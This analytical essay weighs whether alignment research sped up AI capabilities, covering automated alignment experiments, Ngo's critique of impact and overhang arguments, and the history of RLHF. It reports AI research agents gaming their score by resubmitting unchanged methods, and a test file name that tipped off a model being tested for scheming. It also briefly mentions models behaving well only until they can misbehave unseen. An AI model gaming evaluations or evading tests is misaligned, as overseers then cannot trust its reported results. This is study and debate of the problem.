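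The plan can also fail without any AI wanting power. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) consider a nearly identical plan and assume that the AIs doing the research are not secretly working against people. Even then, someone has to combine the evidence at each step into one estimate of whether the next model is safe. Researchers can't release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests, and must judge how much those proxies show.

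Using AIs as researchers could make these judgments worse in ways that people miss. Training rewards AIs for work that human reviewers approve of, so their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a hundred studies may provide little more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that the test is for scheming. A person would probably not make that mistake, and might not think to look for it. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in AI safety the first clear sign might be a catastrophe.

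In reply to such worries, Leike argues that a human-level AI researcher would produce work that human experts can read, and that taste and judgment take up only a small part of a researcher's time. A reader of his essay answered that judgment is part of every step, including choosing which results to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody could check every judgment separately.

### Automated alignment research

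Anthropic has begun to test parts of the plan. In August 2026 it published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules).

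Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a model from 40% to 70% closed half of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

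Anthropic reports that the agents made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Letting a human researcher choose the agents' starting direction didn't improve the results.

The agents' lead over human researchers is less impressive than it first appears. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The 20% is the average of six people's proposals, while the 85% averages the best results of several automated runs. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.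 The agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The team says it isn't a direct comparison, and treats it as evidence that AI can supply promising methods for people to refine.

Another test is closer to the successive-generations plan. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, worked on aligning an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and, with only about 2,400 training examples, brought the early version to an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

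The experiment is good evidence that AI can fix faults that people already know how to measure, but weak evidence about the faults that worry Bowkis and colleagues, which people can't measure well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and their paper's title now refers only to "well-characterized" failures, unlike the title of an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

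Ngo objects to this work because he thinks an AI good at alignment research will be good at AI research in general. He suggests that if companies had automated alignment research a few years earlier, it might well have invented reasoning models, which are much more capable because they work through a problem at length before answering. The capability externality he fears comes from the agents themselves, whereas the checks in the August experiment show only that the agents' methods did little damage to the small models' general ability. An agent that can search the literature, train a model, read a score and improve its method can do the same with a benchmark for mathematics or coding.

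Speeding up both kinds of research equally doesn't help safety catch up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment needs six more years of work at today's pace and dangerous AI is four years away. If automation doubles the speed of both, alignment takes three years and dangerous AI arrives in two. Alignment is still late, and people have had less time to prepare. To finish in those two years, alignment research would have to go at three times today's pace.

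The best argument for Marks's position is that companies will automate capabilities research whatever safety teams do, so safety teams that refuse to automate will fall further behind. Anthropic says in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that its models already help develop their successors. But the argument depends on a guess about what other people would have done. It also doesn't address the problem that automation helps most where an agent can get a quick, reliable score, and that capabilities research has more such scores than alignment research does. Chen and colleagues share this worry, because the harder alignment faults may appear only when an AI works for days on end, and each attempt to fix them could take a long, expensive run.

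## The case that impact arguments made the drift worse

Richard Ngo thinks the field went wrong in large part because of guesses about what other people would have done. In *What just happened?* he agrees that alignment research drifted toward capabilities, and traces this through OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. But he blames the habit of justifying research by its expected consequences. A theory of impact is such a justification, so on his view a researcher who filled in an X-Risk Sheet would be repeating the habit that caused the drift.

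Ngo criticises a culture he calls "pragmatic alignment", whose members used and accepted arguments from consequences about how to make advanced AI go well, and almost never called out anyone for misusing them. They said they wanted alignment to advance faster than capabilities, and he accuses them of "pessimization", a tendency to produce the opposite of what one says one wants. He claims that nobody should trust such people, or a community that fails to hold them accountable, with great power. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because working that out would take the same large-scale reasoning about consequences that he distrusts.

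### How a convenient argument spreads

The future could go many ways, and the past could have too if someone had acted differently, so a researcher can nearly always find a scenario in which her project helps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad project would help in 20% of the futures a researcher might imagine, and a good project in 50%. If she thinks through ten independent futures and keeps the most favourable one, she will find at least one where the project helps 89% of the time for the bad project (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and 99.9% of the time for the good one. Her colleagues therefore learn almost nothing from her favourable story. If she had to pick one future before working out what happens in it, the good project would look helpful two and a half times as often as the bad one.

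Incentives then influence which impact story researchers come to believe, even if nobody lies. Among these incentives, Ngo lists the need to have an impact, the fear of wasting one's potential, and the attraction of money, prestige and power. One commenter on the post said that people rarely decide to do harm for money. Instead, the commenter said, their beliefs shift until the rewarded action looks acceptable or even helpful, and clever people produce cleverer justifications.

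Colleagues could catch this, but Ngo says that they, himself included, were too charitable and too afraid of criticising powerful people. While writing, he reread an old post by Adam Shimi on the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

Finally, the meaning of "alignment research" gradually loosens. In a comment, Ngo gives a deliberately simplified history of how this happened. Christiano justified his work on RLHF as a first step toward scalable oversight, though Ngo says the step after RLHF more or less never came. Amodei then scaled up language models, partly on the grounds that RLHF needed a model strong enough to learn from it. People came to see RLHF as a central example of alignment research, and then Amodei as a central example of someone who cared about alignment. Training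 a larger model could then count as a contribution to safety.

### The overhang argument

Ngo's main example concerns overhangs, which are stocks of unused means for making AI more capable, such as chips that nobody has yet used for training. If researchers find a powerful method when chips are plentiful, they can scale it up much faster than if chips were scarce, and the world gets little warning. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed this possibility in 2008, but only as a background worry. Later, some safety researchers used it as a reason to push AI forward immediately, so that the easy gains would be used up before systems became dangerous.

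Christiano, whom Ngo quotes, applied the idea to agents built from language models. He thought neglecting them would leave "dry tinder", because once the incentives rose, investment would rush in and pick up all the easy gains at once. He accepted that some progress takes time regardless of spending, but still expected more investment now to slow progress significantly later. He also said he would much rather training transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since developers who are already spending heavily have less room for a sudden jump.

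A commenter who defended the argument said Ngo had misread it. According to the commenter, its supporters had always agreed that pushing AI forward would bring the dangerous period sooner, but they thought the period would also last longer. They valued months near dangerous capability more than earlier ones, because governments would then have something to react to and researchers would have realistic systems to study.

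Suppose AI must go through a dangerous period between becoming useful and becoming able to take over, and that doubling the number of chips halves the length of that period.

| Case | Enters the stretch | Chip stock | Time to cross | Leaves the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early push | January 2028 | 1 unit | 24 months | January 2030 |
| No early push | January 2032 | 2 units | 12 months | January 2033 |
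| Early push that also attracts money for chips | January 2028 | 2 units | 12 months | January 2029 |

The early push adds 12 months inside the stretch and loses 48 months before it, so it is worthwhile only if a month inside is worth more than four months before. That isn't absurd, and someone who thinks early alignment research is nearly worthless would favor the push. But in the last row, the push loses 48 months and adds none.

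Ngo thinks the last row is close to what happened. Success in AI redirected an enormous amount of capital, and he cites a figure that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. The defender accepted that impressive AI could undermine the argument by attracting enough money for chips, though he thought the details were complicated. Another commenter replied that chip production would have sped up whenever the race started, and more steeply if it had started later. A reader who used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing now thinks a four-year delay wouldn't have made later progress much faster.

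Ngo also objects that safety researchers kept finding reasons to loosen whichever limit on AI progress was supposed to hold. The argument needs at least one input to stay scarce, but people in the field have argued for speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, for helping AI researchers get American visas, and for starting a Europe-wide AI project. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed limiting factor is always one that no safety researcher has worked on yet. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Ngo that faster algorithmic progress would relieve the overhang in chips. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make that overhang worse.

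His last objection involves the software-only singularity, a runaway acceleration in which AI systems keep finding better algorithms without needing more chips. Ngo doesn't expect one, but he says many safety researchers now take it seriously, including Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt and Tom Davidson. If they are right, a shortage of chips won't hold progress back, and everyone who pushed AI forward to reduce the overhang was bringing that acceleration closer.

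The defender answered that AI researchers need chips to think and to test their ideas, so even a software-only singularity would go more slowly with fewer chips. This is a good reply, and it shows that a person can hold both beliefs without contradiction, but the argument is still weak. Suppose doubling the number of chips would speed up the crossing by only a quarter. Then the crossing takes 24 months with the early push and about 19 without it. The push gains 5 months inside the stretch and loses 48 before it, so a month inside would have to be worth about ten before it. The more a person believes that software can improve without extra hardware, the weaker the case for the push looks.

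Another commenter accepted the defence in principle but thought the timing was about as bad as possible, because the runaway will probably coincide with the fastest growth in chip spending. Even Sam Marks, who defends most of Christiano's choices, called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

When Ngo asked for a write-up of the best version of this theory of impact, the defender knew of no great one. He suggested Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the posts by Christiano that Ngo had already discussed. For years, people used the theory to justify speeding up AI, yet even its defenders can't point to a full statement of its steps and assumptions.

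### Ngo's remedies

Ngo compares arguments about marginal impact to an investor saying that the market is in a bubble but that he will sell before it bursts. The investor mistakenly treats other people's decisions as fixed when they are linked to his own. Ngo says researchers made the same mistake with chatbots. They told themselves that somebody else would build chatbots anyway, but the most likely builders were other safety-minded researchers with the same excuse.

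Suppose three such groups could each launch a product that sets off a boom, and nobody else could do so for two years. Each group correctly concludes that its counterfactual impact is zero, because holding back alone would change nothing. But if all three held back, the boom would come two years later. Each group is reasoning honestly, but it considers only its own choice when it should consider what all three could do together.

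Ngo's first remedy is therefore to choose as if you were deciding for many people. His reasons are that others may copy you, your choice sets a norm, and people who think as you do will probably reach the same decision. He expects people who follow this rule to be much less likely to join an unethical organisation to limit its harm, or to race because "we're the good guys".

Ngo's advice to choose as if deciding for many people is good, but it doesn't settle the question as cleanly as he hopes. One commenter imagined that everyone worried about catastrophe had left AI development fifteen years ago. In that scenario, Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on more slowly, and the people in charge would never have spoken about extinction. Another participant noted that the commenter had applied Ngo's own rule and reached the opposite conclusion. People who follow the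 rule still have to predict what would happen if many others acted the same way, and they can still choose the prediction that suits them.

Ngo also wants people to state publicly the beliefs a decision depends on, and later either admit that events have disproved them or say openly that their reasons have changed. He wants individuals to do this because no one person has to answer for a group statement. He gives Christiano some credit for publishing a retrospective on RLHF, but finds it defensive. Geoffrey Irving came closest to writing his own retrospective when he explained why he had joined the UK AI Security Institute. Irving wrote that safety work at companies also speeds up AI, and that he thought the arguments for doing it were often correct but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

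A third remedy is to give up some money, prestige or power. Ngo's examples are MIRI and a researcher known as Janus. MIRI kept its research private by default for fear of advancing capabilities. Janus knew, more than a year before it became common knowledge, that models do better when prompted to reason step by step, and Ngo understands that she kept fairly quiet about it for the same reason. But, as Jan Kulveit pointed out, people get almost no credit for steps they didn't take.

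Ngo had contrasted these outsiders with Amodei, who he said was unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper. He retracted this after commenters told him that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months. One of them had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had inferred this attitude from Amodei's position as team lead and senior author. Earlier in the post, he still cites the paper's release as evidence that Amodei had no coherent plan.

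Other parts of the history depend on Ngo's memory. He remembers Altman making the overhang argument in person in 2022 or 2023, though he also links to a blog post. He remembers people at DeepMind saying that language models were a safer path than reinforcement learning, but not who said it first. He doesn't clearly remember how the ChatGPT team justified its launch, and supplies the reasoning he expects they used. His memories are some evidence, since he was there for part of this history, but accusing people of rationalising requires better evidence of what they were thinking than accusing them of causing bad results.

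### Rationalisation or honest error

Ngo infers insincerity from inconsistency, and some of his inferences are stronger than others. Altman's chip plans are strong evidence because they contradict his stated reason for hurrying. Ngo's argument about RLHF is weaker. He argues that anyone scared of reinforcement learning should have hesitated to pioneer RLHF, yet safety researchers at all three companies built language models and then applied RLHF to them. But using reinforcement learning to adjust a model that has already learned from human writing is very different from using it to train an agent from scratch, and a sincere person could accept the first and fear the second.

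Several readers offered explanations that don't involve self-deception. Some thought people disagreed about hard empirical questions. Under the first post in Ngo's sequence, also called *What just happened?*, one reader suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, in which case a lopsided result doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, thought Ngo gave too little weight to how bad people are at strategy in general. He noted that MIRI itself had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo thought Dai was probably overstating this, and replied that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, because it began with theory that never got far enough to be dangerous.

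Some direct evidence also counts against Ngo's view. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky, a severe critic of the field, had praised an early OpenAI paper on learning from human preferences. Another explained that Yudkowsky liked it because the researchers had measured where their method broke down. Ngo said this moved him a little toward thinking the work was a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight. Christiano and his colleague Jacob Hilton also left OpenAI for a small theory group, an odd move for people who mostly wanted prestige. Ngo answered that a few years at a leading company may be enough to get most of the prestige on offer.

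Ngo says he can't show that the work did more harm than good, because its defenders appeal to counterfactuals that nobody can evaluate. He would like the community to treat such appeals as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity, for example by being willing to call out a boss's harmful research. One commenter would rather people did their best to reason about counterfactuals, and sometimes rationalised, than have norms so strict that they also rule out good strategies. Ngo's rule also applies to the claim that the field pessimized its goal, since that claim compares the field with some other course it could have taken. A critic argued that the natural comparison is with a world where the field did nothing, and he thought alignment would be worse off there at the same level of capability.

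### Private theories and checked ones

Ngo's evidence counts heavily against theories of impact that researchers keep in their heads, but much less against the demand to write them down. This is partly because his second remedy, stating the beliefs behind a decision and admitting when they fail, is nearly the same demand. Anyone writing down the overhang argument would have had to say which input would stay scarce, and readers could then have asked what should happen if investment in chips surged.

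Publishing a theory of impact isn't enough to prevent drift, though. Anthropic's team stated its theory in its first paper, arguing that people should tackle a problem directly if they can, and that capable language models had finally made this possible for alignment. Ngo's complaint is that the team had no assistant to align, so it built one in order to make it helpful, honest and harmless. The project went ahead even though its reasoning was public.

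Stating a theory and having a colleague attack it may not be enough either. Ngo remembers hearing at OpenAI that WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, was alignment work because a model that can look things up will be more honest. A commenter who worked on the company's reinforcement learning team remembers telling everyone involved that this was obviously not a good theory of impact, but the work continued. This is one person's recollection, written years later. If it is accurate, the commenter found the weak link but had no power to do anything about it. Wentworth's Carol fails differently, because she never looks for the weak link.

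### Would deep understanding resist rationalisation?

Ngo would prefer that people of high integrity aim at deep scientific understanding. He developed part of this view earlier in *Defining alignment research* (2024), arguing that it is very hard to sort research by its impacts. Early physicists, for example, studied the stars and ended up with laws that apply to everything on Earth.

Ngo proposed sorting research by two features of the work itself. The first is whether it looks at a model's average or worst behaviour. The second is whether it tries to make something work, describe behaviour, or explain the thinking behind that behaviour. Scaling up models sits at one corner, since it is engineering for better average performance. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, sits at the opposite corner. Ngo would call research near that corner alignment research. He would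 call most machine learning neither alignment nor capabilities research, because it only improves performance on narrow tasks.

These features have an advantage over forecasts, because a reviewer can see today whether a project studies rare failures or average scores, without guessing what would have happened otherwise. But Ngo admits that where each field belongs is "inherently subjective", so a researcher has some room to place her own work favourably.

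More seriously, the choice of features depends on a theory of impact. Ngo expects that studying how networks think will eventually produce principles that hold even for very intelligent systems in unfamiliar situations, and that people can use them to keep such systems safe. Each step could fail. The work could also advance capabilities, as MIRI feared and Ngo acknowledges. When a reader of his first post raised this tension, Ngo replied that he had intuitions about why conceptual progress favours alignment much more than other work does, but that he still had a deep gap to bridge. He is making a claim about differential progress without the supporting argument, and he would be suspicious of that claim from anyone else.

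Deep understanding is also slow to check. Ngo thinks agent foundations is going very well, and says he now understands why other scientists often take decades to recognise a breakthrough. Another commenter thought intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those in physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same before Newton or Darwin, but conceded that it's hard to tell a messy subject from one we don't yet understand. This uncertainty can reassure someone who wants to keep working on a beautiful theory for a whole career. One early contributor to agent foundations wrote that he loves it as an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, but sees little connection to the AI systems companies are building now.

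Other readers hoped that plain rules would work better than either forecasts or scientific taste. One suggested asking what a five-year-old would say, and listed the answers: tell the truth, don't hide your views, don't accelerate capabilities. The objection is that people can pick convenient rules as easily as convenient forecasts, and that even sincere people disagree about what honesty requires. The reply was that rules are harder to change once a community has formed around them. Someone who reasons from consequences can always say, perhaps sincerely, that new evidence changed her mind, but she can only drop a shared rule publicly. A written theory of impact would also be somewhat harder to change if its author had written down in advance what would make her stop.

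## Did RLHF research speed up commercial chatbots?

The most concrete charge against alignment researchers is that they helped set off the chatbot boom. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in *What just happened?* Ngo calls the launch one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI. RLHF, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, came largely from people who worried about catastrophic risk. Whether their work was a mistake depends on whether RLHF made chatbots usable, how much sooner RLHF arrived because of them, and what safety gained in return. People often conflate these questions. RLHF could have been essential to ChatGPT even if another company was a month away from inventing it. The work could also have brought ChatGPT forward by a year and still have been worth doing.

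### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them a score to maximise. They gave a safety reason, which they connected to worries about misaligned AI. Nobody knows how to write a formula for scrambling an egg well, and a robot trained on a rough one may satisfy it while doing something its owner doesn't want. They also gave a practical reason. Reinforcement learning had mostly succeeded where the goal was easy to score, and they argued that removing that limit would make it useful for much more.

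Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network then learned to predict those choices by assigning a reward to each moment. It modeled the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B as e^A / (e^A + e^B), where A and B are the clips' total rewards. The probability is 50% if the totals are equal, 73% if A is higher by 1, and 88% if A is higher by 2. The agent trained to maximize the predicted reward while contractors continued to compare clips. The agent needed human feedback on less than 1% of its actions, and learned to do a backflip from about an hour of a person's time.

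Other researchers had trained agents on human feedback since at least 2009, and Christiano and colleagues describe their contribution as scaling the approach up to deep learning.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he meant to have a version for language models by the middle of 2018, but a 2017 prototype hadn't looked promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, built a larger team to do the work. This led to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which called reward learning for language a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue a passage cheerfully or descriptively, and to summarise articles. With only 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its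 stylistic continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

The summaries were less impressive. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps because some raters used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Training too hard for a reward can also cause problems. The *Compendium of problems with RLHF* repeats Christiano's story about an OpenAI model that was trained too hard for positive sentiment and wrote about wedding parties whatever the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues guarded against this by penalizing their model whenever it strayed far from the original model.

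Christiano says he took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and that the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021. The product version was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described as alignment research in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They reasoned that a language model learns to predict the next word on a web page, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They hired 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 first on the contractors' demonstrations of good answers, then with RLHF on their rankings.

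InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it should have used only the text it was given (21% against 41%). It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect, but it was no less biased. It got worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. They mostly reversed these losses by changing the training. So RLHF made the model much easier to use without making it much better at the tests capabilities researchers cared about. A safety team that checked only those tests for capability externalities would have found almost none and missed the commercial effect.

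OpenAI got from InstructGPT to ChatGPT by way of WebGPT, a web-browsing model that people at the company justified as a way to make AI more honest. John Schulman, who had developed the reinforcement learning algorithm used in InstructGPT, was working on WebGPT by 2021. According to Ngo, whose account of WebGPT is partly second-hand, the honesty argument persuaded several alignment-motivated researchers to join the project. Ngo quotes a team member describing ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and RLHF, and OpenAI dropped the unreliable browsing.

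DeepMind reached the same design through Irving. In *The Infinity Machine*, a history that Ngo quotes, Sebastian Mallaby credits Irving with persuading DeepMind to take language models seriously. Irving started work on Gopher, the company's first large language model, in 2020 and then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title described the work as improving the alignment of dialogue agents. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

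Anthropic's first paper presented a language assistant as a place to study alignment, and the company then trained one with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Helpfulness is also what customers pay for. According to Ngo, the examples of harm in that paper mostly involved things like gender bias and insulting language, which matter to a company's reputation but are far from catastrophic. Anthropic later replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from AI. Ngo does credit the company for not releasing its Claude chatbot before ChatGPT.

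### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence two months after ChatGPT's release. He said he still stood behind the work, mainly because RLHF was a first step towards harder methods. He had long thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected this basic version to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well only until it could get away with misbehaving. He wanted to work on fixes such as debate, but before 2017 most researchers he talked to weren't interested because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. Debate also needs the same machinery as RLHF, since both train a model on a reward learned from an expensive overseer.

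He also argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and companies had other tricks for fixing obvious problems. In the comments he said ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. He thought it became popular because ordinary users could easily try it and talk to it directly, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

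His third argument was that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway, and that this became more certain as it became more valuable. He expected Schulman to have done this or something equally good. He also disliked the idea of delaying AI by declining to make it do what people want, and compared it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones. (He added the overhang argument too.)

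Christiano made concessions that his critics don't usually mention. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He said the most compelling argument against his work was that safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked at smaller scale. This undermines the first-step argument, which is his best one. He also wrote that improving RLHF doesn't automatically count as alignment research, and that each project needs its own argument for why it addresses important failures.

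### Did RLHF make chatbots usable?

Ngo's main evidence against Christiano comes from the InstructGPT paper, in which raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a model with 175 billion. Ngo adds that the larger model had gone through supervised fine-tuning. If that were right, RLHF would have beaten supervised training with a model less than a hundredth the size, and Christiano's claim that supervised training would have done nearly as well would look very weak.

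But Ngo has misread the paper. The larger model in this comparison is plain GPT-3, which was trained on neither the demonstrations nor the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues did train a supervised model with 175 billion parameters, but the chart Ngo cites uses it only as a baseline, plotting how often raters preferred each model's answers to the baseline's. The famous result therefore shows the combined effect of demonstrations and RLHF, and we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from RLHF.

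The paper also reports that the full-sized InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against a baseline that appears from context to be the supervised model. The last result is good evidence that RLHF added something that supervised training on that data had not, though the supervised model won more than a quarter of the time.

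Ngo reports in a footnote that Beth Barnes thinks the result probably reflects overfitting, because InstructGPT trained on the preferences of the people who then graded it. This kind of training produces whatever the raters reward, including their quirks, as the copied summaries had shown. Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this with raters who had produced none of the training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. That answers much of the objection, although the new raters may share the old ones' weaknesses, such as a liking for confident answers. The prompts may also have favoured InstructGPT, because they came mostly from customers trying an earlier version of it, who were already writing the kind of instructions that plain GPT-3 handled badly.

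Another comparison is between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained by supervised learning on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests that showed a real but modest improvement from the first to the second. A commenter who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 found them unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Neither account settles much, because OpenAI may have used different data for the two models. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison leaves out most of what human feedback contributes.

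Average quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. One reader suggested that RLHF matters less for producing good answers than for preventing terrible ones, and that companies decide whether to release a chatbot mostly by how bad its worst answers are. Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023, seemed to illustrate this when it became hostile to users. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and was Christiano's most persistent critic in the comments, took Sydney's behavior as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't commercially viable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither used RLHF. Ngo now cites Sydney as a chatbot trained without RLHF, but in the 2023 exchange that was only a guess by the writer Gwern.

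RLHF probably did a lot to make chatbots safe enough for a cautious company to release, and Christiano was too quick to dismiss that effect. But nobody has reported a fair test of supervised training on much better dialogues, so the evidence doesn't show that it would have failed.

### How much sooner did it arrive?

The earlier research on human feedback suggests that somebody would have tried it on language models before long. Böhm and colleagues used human ratings to train a summarising model in the same year as Ziegler and colleagues. But these were small experiments, far from a product. Habryka pointed out that no company besides OpenAI and Anthropic had built an RLHF pipeline, and he didn't count Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He overlooked Sparrow, but Irving led that project, so it fits his argument. He also put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year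 and a half, when it was nearly two and a half years, which makes the lack of competition more surprising.

Habryka recalled safety researchers telling him that RLHF couldn't be a commercial bottleneck, because if it were, people more interested in capabilities would already be working on it. He admitted he might be misremembering the details. Christiano replied that he had always expected RLHF to happen sooner or later, and that his team did it before it was a big deal commercially.

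Christiano also thought that people would have noticed how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so on this view ChatGPT brought the boom forward by a few months at most. This is a reasonable argument about the decision to release ChatGPT but a poor one about RLHF research, because OpenAI used RLHF to train GPT-4 too. Without RLHF, GPT-4 might not have impressed the public nearly as much.

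Both sides think that making language models bigger mattered more than RLHF. Christiano said the strongest case that safety researchers did harm rests on their part in training large language models, and Habryka guessed that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased investment more than ChatGPT did. But RLHF was one of the reasons people gave for scaling up. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao reports that Dario Amodei told her in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough that people could give it feedback and have a meaningful conversation with it about human values. Mallaby quotes Irving recalling that they struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

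Mallaby concludes that the scaling Amodei, Irving and Christiano favoured ended up starting a destabilising race. Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2. Hao doubts the race was inevitable, and argues that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers and Altman's talent for raising money, could have started it. Ngo thinks she underestimates how quickly computing power was getting cheaper, which would have let others start it eventually. If Hao is right, the safety researchers who helped OpenAI bear much more responsibility than Christiano's estimates suggest. If Ngo is right on this point, they brought forward a race that was coming anyway, and the question is by how long.

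### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka's best guess in January 2023 was that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research. He credited at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. When Christiano called the figure unreasonable, Habryka explained it roughly like this:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 is between $200 billion and $500 billion.
2. Investment varies by about half of that from year to year, depending on the market and on which products take off.
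3. About half of the variation depends on products, which gives $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. ChatGPT would have to account for between 8% and 20% of this to be worth $10 billion, and that seemed about right to him.

The main weakness is in the last step, where Habryka began with $10 billion and worked out what share would produce it. The calculation therefore shows only that his guess isn't absurd. Every input is also a guess, and small changes multiply. If each of the two halves could be anything from a quarter to three quarters, and ChatGPT's share anything from 5% to 40%, a figure that Habryka said wouldn't be totally crazy, the answer ranges from about $0.6 billion to about $112 billion.

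In the comments, one person thought the total was inflated. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in a year, and spent $2 on equipment for every $1 on salaries, each would need to hire about 55,000 people at $300,000 a year, when they employed only 100,000 to 200,000 in total. Someone else replied that the total is easier to believe if it includes chips. Christiano pointed out a mathematical error that had made Habryka's estimate look harder to defend than it was. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, so a hundred causes worth $10 billion each could produce a typical variation in investment of $100 billion (100 × 10² = 100²).

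More basically, an amount of money doesn't measure how much time was lost. Ten billion dollars that would have arrived six months later anyway is much less harmful than ten billion that would never have arrived. Christiano therefore suggested asking how many dollars ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long. He was willing to accept $10 billion if it meant a 2–5% increase in total investment, and estimated that this would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He guessed that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks.

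Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go to companies aiming directly at general AI, which made it three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment. He also worried about a race between Google and Microsoft that would make regulation harder. When UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. The two men's estimates in weeks differed by a factor of four to eight, and neither had much evidence for his own number.

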